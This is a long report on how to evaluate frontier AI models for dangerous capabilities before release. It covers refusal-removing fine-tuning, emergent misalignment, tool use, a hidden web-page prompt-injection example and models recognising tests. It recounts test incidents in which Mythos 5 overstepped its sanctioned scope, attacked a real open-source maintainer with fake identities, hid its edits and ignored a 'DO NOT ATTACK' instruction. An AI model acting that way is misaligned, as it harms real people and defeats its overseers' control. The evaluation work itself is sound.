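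In a test of Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on one of two research problems, one involving rare-earth elements and the other viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

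The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but had doubts about the method. Models keep getting modestly better, and Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round their weaknesses, and that people will then suddenly be able to do much more with them. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz wrote, and asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

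It seems fair to ask Anthropic to say beforehand what results would mean that the model had reached CB-2. For example, it could have set the threshold at two teams of non-specialists scoring at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. Such a rule might turn out to be wrong, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic followed it.

Mowshowitz had also complained, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the new CB-2 wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. Speed is one of them, because a team that does the estimated 15 working days of work in two can try many more ideas, even if it still needs its own expert to pick the good ones.

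METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release for a different ability, its skill at AI research. METR considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results testers can verify. This doesn't contradict the biology findings, since designing a new weapon depends on judgments that nobody can quickly check. Still, a substantial improvement in one area is a reason to examine other areas more closely.

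### Test scores and real help

A model can do well on a written test and still be of little help to someone in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks, including growing cells, that together modelled the work of building a virus.

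The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About 5.2% of those with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those without. A written test would suggest a very different result. In 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and some with Claude as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the set-up, in which the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it.

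Both results could be right, because planning and laboratory work are different steps. In the invented example, better plans alone would not even double the overall chance of success.

Hong and colleagues did not show that the models were useless, though. The percentages correspond to only four people with AI and five without. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths or nearly tripling it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

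The models are also well over a year old, which is a long time in this field. Model A's reviewers should take the trial as a reason to doubt that written tests measure real help, but they should not rely on it for reassurance about a model released today. They could use the written test to decide whether a laboratory trial is worth the expense, and ask the developer to start one well before the 30 days begin.

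### Harms that thresholds leave out

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), hacking did more than anything else to change the company's assessment of its own risks that month. Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability and restricts their use for hacking. But a reviewer who checked a model only against the policy's thresholds would miss the ability that has worried the US government most.

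Other harms are individually too small to appear on any list of catastrophes. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

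A court may reject these allegations, but no biology or hacking threshold would have led a reviewer to look for such harms. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a chatbot that encouraged the delusions of one teenager, or even of many people, would fall far below that. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold comes closer, but it concerns people who deliberately use a model to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

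Starting from expected use works much better here. People in distress and children were always going to talk to a popular chatbot. A reviewer of Model A could therefore test long conversations with simulated users who become steadily more confused or desperate, and ask clinicians to read the results. Testing single questions wouldn't be enough, because a model might answer the first message well but respond badly after the fiftieth. The biologists on the team can't do this work, so it needs its own budget and staff.

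### "Almost anything can be misused"

A common objection to testing for dangerous abilities is that useful models would fail. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, and a model that can explain why a virus spreads could help design a vaccine against it. The ICRC limits weapons reviews to normal or expected use for a related reason. A rule that failed Model A for containing any information a criminal could use would also fail a chemistry textbook.

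Overcautious safeguards do make a system less useful. When Fable 5's safeguards reacted to a biology question, the system switched the user to a less capable model, and this often happened with harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update cut these switches by about 85% in its tests.

A threshold applies to the danger a model adds. In the invented example, an attacker with internet access already has a 0.15% chance of success, and the team is measuring how much Model A raises it. A model that repeats a textbook adds no danger, and Anthropic's experts would rate it 0. A model that crosses a threshold doesn't have to be banned. Anthropic has treated several models as having reached CB-1 and sells them with extra safeguards.

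This reply is convincing as long as the team chooses the right comparison. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last. A reviewer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see a small increase every time and might never object. Yet after ten releases, which would take 16 months at one release every 49 days, the attack would be about six times as likely to succeed. Anthropic avoids this problem in its CB-2 threshold by comparing new models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

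But a fixed starting point can make a release look worse than it is. If people can already download a model that gives the same help, keeping Model A off the market prevents very little. The team should therefore report two comparisons. Comparing Model A with the AI of 2023 keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed, and comparing it with the best models anyone can use today without safeguards shows how much difference its release would make.

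## Testing what fine-tuning can change

A threshold applies only to the version of Model A that the team tests. Customers will be able to retrain the model from month 2, and anyone will be able to from month 9. Retrained versions may behave quite differently from the one the team tested.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so that it gives answers it was already capable of giving, or it can add ability the model lacked. Before fine-tuning, a model that refuses to help with a harmful task is as useless to a malicious user as one that lacks the ability, but the model that refuses only needs its refusals weakened.

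Suppose Model A works alone on a 100-question test about a hazardous task, and the team has already set the threshold at 50%. The team tests the released version, removes its refusals and tests it again, then trains it on the subject and tests it a third time.

| Version of Model A | Score |
|---|---|
| As released | 5% |
| With refusals removed | 35% |
| With refusals removed, then trained on the subject | 42% |

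The released version looks very safe, but most of the gap between its score and the threshold comes from refusals. Removing them adds 30 points, and training on the subject adds another 7. A team that tested only the released version could tell refusals from mistakes by reading the answers, but it wouldn't know how many of the refused questions Model A could answer, how much work it would take to remove the refusals, or how much the model could learn from training.

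OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in 2025, is an extreme example of how fine-tuning can change test results. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, which also removed its refusals, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

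### How easily refusals weaken

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data could undo a model's safety training. Ordinary, harmless data could also weaken it, though less.

Measurements have since become much broader. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model's worst-case rating was above 0.74.

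These ratings are based only on versions that kept at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because careless retraining can produce a model that complies with every request but does poorly on such a test. Without this condition, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering, but these mostly failed. The most successful defence lowered the worst-case rating by 0.12. However, the model with that defence scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, so few customers would want it.

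All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures don't apply to Model A. But in a few experiments by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones. A reviewer should therefore assume that anyone who wants to remove an open-weight model's refusals can do so, unless the developer has good evidence otherwise.

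### Customers who mean no harm

Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at a task. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data such as general instructions, programming exercises, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They counted how many of 288 harmful requests each version complied with.

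In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning raised it from 0.7% to 84.4%. If 2,000 customers each fine-tuned a version of Model A and the results were similar, about 1,200 of those versions would have noticeably weaker refusals, and the customers might never find out. The real number could be much lower, since Model A is a different model and its customers would use different data.

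A reviewer can't easily predict from the training data which versions will have weaker refusals, so the only safe course is to test the finished version. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals and training on mathematics problems usually didn't, but in one of the eight models mathematics weakened them by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance when Cao and colleagues repeated the same training on the same model with a different random starting point, typically by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26.

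In the same experiments, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well after fine-tuning as before, even though the fine-tuned models refused less often. A developer that hosts its model might therefore be able to run such a classifier alongside every customer's version and catch harmful requests that the version no longer refuses. The experiments did not test this against customers trying to defeat the classifier.

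Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave disturbing answers, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions that weren't about programming. The original model almost never gave such answers.

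This broad change in behaviour is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the code alone can't explain it. A test made up only of harmful requests could miss the problem, so the team also needs to ask retrained versions of Model A open questions on ordinary subjects and read the answers.

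### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The researchers then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods to further train the larger of its two gpt-oss models.

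One version of the model, trained to stop refusing, refused almost no unsafe requests and lost none of its general ability. Another was trained on specialist biology material with access to a web browser, and a third on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, the first threshold in its Preparedness Framework. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On further biology tests run with SecureBio, the two models did about equally well.

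Training on hacking puzzles made little difference. The retrained version still scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. One reason is that gpt-oss had not refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Removing refusals and adding the browser produced much of the improvement in biology, but browsing rarely helped with hacking.

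OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results in deciding to publish the model's weights. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

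The test is still a useful example to follow, partly because Wallace and colleagues describe its weaknesses. They did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

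The reassuring results are out of date. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers wrote that even leading models struggled to carry out complex hacking operations from start to finish. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model can now build complete working attacks on its own.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

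If a model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals would reveal much less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first filtered out documents containing terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and the filtered models lost no measured ability in unrelated subjects.

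The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier defences, which developers add after the main training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of those earlier defences.

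These are strong results against a cheap attack. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's test could spend 10,000 times as much. More money alone might not be enough, because the researchers had already gone through their whole collection of text twice, and a richer attacker would need more text as well as more computing.

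The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The tests mostly measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person needs in a laboratory.

Removing only some of the material from the training data may have very little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues later compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had this reduction, and found no clear difference in biological ability.

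The Chinese company Moonshot AI recently tried to limit a model's hacking ability by removing training data. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its hacking ability rose during this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the rise to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from both before it made the open-weight version.

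Moonshot then tested the models on tasks that involved breaking into real software through recently disclosed flaws, allowing up to three attempts at each. A version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. The extra training would have added about 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

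The 9.5-point drop is smaller than the word "removed" might suggest, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. By Moonshot's measurements, the change also moved the model from above to below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival that scored 85.7%. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of hacking ability with an open model, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check this because Moonshot made the test and keeps it private.

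Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot also kept the coding tasks in its training and built on a model that already had some hacking skill, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

For a reviewer, the 90.5% score is at least as important as the 81%. It comes from nearly the same model with the security material left in, so it gives a rough idea of how much performance someone might restore by training the released version on similar material. A reviewer who had set a maximum score of 85% for this test should not treat 81% as a pass.

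### A fine-tuning service and published weights

Model A's fine-tuning service and its published weights need separate tests because the developer keeps much more control over retraining in the service.

| | Fine-tuning service, month 2 | Published weights, month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can inspect it and reject some | The developer never sees it |
| Amount of training | The developer can set a limit | Only the user's skill, data and money limit it |
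| Testing the new version | The developer can test it before the customer uses it | The user may not test it at all |
| Filters on requests and answers | They still work | The user can leave them out |
| A dangerous version | The developer can switch it off | It can keep circulating |

Hossain and colleagues note that people can design harmful training data that gets past the checks on a developer's fine-tuning service. But limiting the length of an attack and the share of harmful data can help. When the researchers allowed only a short attack, with 2% harmful examples in the data, one defence reduced one model's harmfulness rating from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, the same defence reduced the rating only from 0.56 to 0.41, and it failed on both models against a full-strength attack. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can try to keep customers within such limits, but it can't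 do so once it publishes the weights.

The reviewers should therefore ask the developer to test every customer's version automatically before it goes into use. Cao and colleagues used two AI models to judge whether answers complied with harmful requests, and the judges agreed 98.7% of the time in the main set of experiments, so much of the judging can be done without human readers. The developer would have to generate and judge 576,000 answers to test 2,000 customer versions with 288 requests each. That is about 0.6% of the number of answers a model gives in a day if it handles 100 million requests daily.

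### Retraining Model A

The team first has to choose whom to imitate. For the service, it should imitate both an ordinary business and a customer who hides a harmful purpose. For the published weights, it should imitate a skilled group with money. It doesn't need a separate test for an amateur who can't remove refusals, because a more skilled person can remove them once and post the result for everyone. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already available online.

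The team imitating the skilled group then writes down a budget, such as three engineers for two weeks, 8,000 training examples prepared by specialists, and $20,000 of computing. The budget should reflect what the skilled group could realistically spend. If the team can afford less than that, its report should say so. Otherwise, readers may take a low score as a sign that Model A is safe when the testers just ran out of money.

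The engineers first train the model to stop refusing and save a copy, then train that copy on the subject. This lets them measure the effect of each step separately. They have to keep the test questions out of the training data, or they will be measuring what the model has memorized. OpenAI's researchers reserved the hardest hacking puzzles for the final test and blocked web pages that contained solutions. The engineers should also train several copies, since a single run may go unusually badly or well.

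When reviewers retest a fine-tuned model, they need to check its general ability as well as the hazardous task. If Model A scored 42% on that task but had lost half its general knowledge, better training might produce a much higher score. Reviewers should also repeat the refusal tests and the open questions on the versions fine-tuned the way ordinary customers would, because emergent misalignment could otherwise go unnoticed.

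### Comparing it with models people already have

When the team compares Model A with models people can already download, it has to remove those models' refusals and train them in the same way. Suppose the best available open-weight model scores 12% as downloaded and 33% after these changes. Model A would appear to add nothing if the team compared the two released versions, 5% and 12%. It would appear to add 30 points if the team compared the retrained Model A, at 42%, with the open-weight model as downloaded. The fair comparison is between the two retrained models, 42% and 33%, a difference of 9 points.

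Some models need little or no retraining before testers can measure what they can do. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, according to the US standards agency NIST. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Training it not to refuse would probably have changed that result very little, because it didn't refuse in the first place.

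GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a more serious case. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had also published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. A reviewer assessing another open-weight model for hacking today should treat GLM-5.3 as already available to attackers.

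The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. About five months after Anthropic announced it, Fasano and colleagues wrote that an openly available model could do the same. Model A's weights come out in month 9, and a comparison made before month 0 could be badly out of date by then, so the team should repeat it shortly before the weights are released.

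A small difference doesn't prove that a release is harmless, though. Wallace and colleagues warn that small differences add up across open releases, so the team should keep the fixed 50% threshold alongside the comparison.

### Why 42% is not a comfortable pass

Model A's best score of 42% is 8 points below the threshold, but the test has only 100 questions, and a different 100 on the same subject would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the square root of 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 points. To get an upper limit on the true score with 95% confidence, the team has to add about 1.64 standard errors, or 8 points, which already brings Model A to the 50% threshold. With 400 questions, the allowance would fall to 4 points.

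The score also depends on the budget. Suppose the engineers recorded these results as they added training examples:

| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 38% |
| 4,000 | 40% |
| 8,000 | 42% |

Each doubling added 2 points, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued, four more doublings would bring Model A to 50%. An attacker would need 128,000 examples and, if the computing cost rose in proportion, about $320,000. Collecting that many good examples would be difficult, and progress might well slow before then. Still, the computing would cost less than a third of the budget of $1 million or more that OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

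Several other things could raise the score. An attacker can train ten copies and keep the best, and people who download the weights can wait for better training methods. The 42% also doesn't account for any tools the attacker might connect to the model.

The team therefore needs to set a safety margin before it sees the results. Here it might allow 8 points for the small test and 8 for an attacker with 16 times the budget. Adding the two assumes that both will be needed in full, which is cautious, but caution seems right for a release that nobody can reverse. To pass comfortably, the fully trained version would have to score no more than 34%, and Model A scored 35% before the engineers had taught it anything about the subject.

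## Testing what tools add

Model A scored 42% when given only the question, but few determined users would use it without tools. The developer plans to add a browser and email in month 5, and people can connect their own tools well before then.

### How a model uses a tool

A language model produces text, so it needs another program, called a scaffold, to act on what it writes. The scaffold sends the model the task and a short description of each tool. To look something up, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the word "search" followed by a query. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. This loop can repeat hundreds of times, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or money.

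Giving a model tools does not change its weights. Today's models have already had general training in using tools, so they can often use a new one from a description alone. A person can even replace the scaffold by copying code out of the chat, running it and pasting back the error message. Model A's users could therefore give it a simple code runner on release day, five months before the developer adds any tools.

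Search gives a model facts it never learned, which weakens the protection from filtering dangerous information out of its training data. The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments could still use such information when given a passage containing it, and a browser can fetch such passages. A code runner lets a model test its work and fix its mistakes. Memory, often a file of notes, lets it continue a job too long to fit in the text it can read at once. Several copies of a model can split up a job or check each other's answers.

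More computing time allows longer attempts, or more of them. If one attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. The real gain is usually smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if the task is to break into a computer but much harder if the task is to write a laboratory plan.

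### An estimate from 2023

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compare many such improvements by estimating how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing C does as well with a tool as a model trained with C′ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ ÷ C.

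One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

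Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5. Extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and some methods, such as asking the model to think step by step, needed none. But some were expensive to run. Generating 100 solutions and having a second model pick the best gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

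Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A calculator also improves a much narrower range of work than extra training does. Still, their advice to reviewers remains sound. Many people can make these improvements because they are cheap, so Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. Model A's reviewers left a margin for the small size of their test and for an attacker with more money, but not for tools.

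### What more computing time does

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how models' hacking ability changes with the number of tokens they can use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measures this ability by the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The leading models managed tasks of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A reviewer who tested only at the lower limit would have reported a task length about a seventh of what the same models could manage at the higher one.

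Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and models completed it only when they had at least 30 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, those tokens would cost $150, which would do little to deter a criminal.

More computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model the institute tested stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, and didn't level off in the range tested.

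Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so testing with a small one can understate progress between models. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

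### Listing the tools

Reviewers can start with the tools the developer plans to add, then list those that users could connect themselves. The second list is open-ended. For example, OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that work across a user's apps and take on continuing jobs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that notices a price drop on a television the user bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

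OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its Pro subscribers and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. In effect, any site where the user has an account can become a tool. One person's Dot might have access to a bank and a pharmacy, while another's might have access to the control panel for a factory's heating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that starting with a small group would help the company learn how people used the product, which is sensible but also means OpenAI did not expect to know this before release.

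Listing websites by name is hopeless, so the team should sort tools by what they let the model do. For Model A, the list might look like this:

| What the tool allows | Examples | What the team should test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new material | Browser, file search | Whether Model A finds hazardous methods it never learned |
| Checking its own work | Code runner, design software | How much its scores on hazardous tasks rise |
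| Reading private material | Email, calendar, password manager | Whether it reveals secrets |
| Acting on other people | Email, social media, payments | Fraud, harassment and costly mistakes |
| Moving objects | Robot arm, laboratory equipment | Injury, and help with work that needs hands |

When a new service appears, the team can check which rows it belongs in. This would have covered most of what Dots do, but would still miss a tool with a power that nobody had thought to list.

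### Choosing combinations and budgets

Ten tools make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations of one or more, so the team has to choose which to test. It should pick combinations in which one tool supplies what another lacks. Suppose Model A can read web pages, read a user's email and send messages. A stranger could hide an instruction in a web page telling the model to forward the user's bank letters. Separate tests would miss this risk, because the model couldn't leak the letters with the browser alone, and wouldn't see such an instruction if it used the email tool without reading any text from strangers.

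Next, the team should run each chosen combination at several budgets, perhaps each ten times larger than the last. It should also vary the time and number of attempts allowed, and report every score. If the scores have levelled off, the top one is a fair estimate of what the model can do with those tools. If they are still rising, the top score is only a minimum, and readers need the trend to judge how much further a patient user could get.

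### Model A with a browser and a code runner

The team gives the trained version of Model A two tools and repeats the 100-question hazardous test, blocking web pages that contain the answers. The model can use up to 10 million tokens per question.

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Code runner | 45% |
| Browser | 47% |
| Browser and code runner | 55% |

The tools add 3 and 5 points separately. Together they add 13, because the model can find a method with the browser and then check the calculations by running code. A team that tested the tools one at a time and added up the gains would have predicted 50%.

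Model A has now crossed the 50% threshold, scoring 55% without any further training. With only 100 questions, an unusually easy set could account for the extra 5 points. But the team had decided beforehand that a comfortable pass meant a score of no more than 34%, and 55% is far above that.

The budget matters as much as the choice of tools:

| Tokens allowed per question, with both tools | Score |
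|---|---|
| 100,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | 49% |
| 10 million | 55% |

A team that stopped at a million tokens would have reported 49% and missed the crossing. Each tenfold increase in tokens added 6 points, so 100 million tokens might bring the score to about 61%. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost up to $500 a question, or $50,000 for the whole test. An attacker who needs only a few answers could afford this even if the reviewers could not afford to run the whole test.

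The team also has to give the same tools to the best open-weight model already available. That model scored 33% after retraining, without tools. Comparing that with the 55% Model A scored using tools would suggest that the release adds 22 percentage points, when much of the difference might come from the browser and code runner.

### When a test reaches real people

A model with tools can do damage during a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers had been running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The researchers ran it 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access to download the software they needed, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

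In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

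One agent also left public messages on GitHub, the website that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts that agent had left behind. GitHub thus gave the agents a shared memory that the testers had not intended to provide.

AISI blamed several things besides the model. The exercise was hard, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs made it look impossible to solve by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents not to approach real people. The monitoring was general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only afterwards. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

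Anthropic agrees on the main facts. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, with internet access on and safeguards off. In August, the company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was calling the model's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic had a strong incentive to blame the test conditions, so its harsh judgment of its own model deserves some weight.

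AISI's researchers then replayed the attack with simulated tools that could not reach the internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it often answered that an attack would hurt a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

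Most of the other models in the replays also often attacked after giving the right answer. To test Model A's judgment, reviewers therefore have to give it an email account and watch what it does, not just ask what it would do with one. The account should be on a mail server that connects only to other test accounts, and the browser should open saved copies of websites rather than live ones. This makes the test less realistic, but saved pages are probably good enough for most questions. If a task needs the live internet, someone should have to justify the access, and monitoring software should be able to stop the run immediately. AISI is making similar changes.

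Reviewers should also check that a supposedly closed environment is closed. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which occurred in January 2026, until August.

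### The European investigations

The European Commission may soon decide whether such failures break the law. It is reportedly preparing formal investigations into incidents, separate from the British one, that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

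The main legal difficulty is that the EU's AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on the market but might have little power over dangerous tests before then. But under a broad reading, developers who fear a fine might test with fewer tools and learn less about what their models can do.

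### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly show signs of detecting that they are being tested. Some write in their reasoning that a situation looks simulated. Hiding a test is also hard when the model can explore its surroundings. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent running in a closed environment on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

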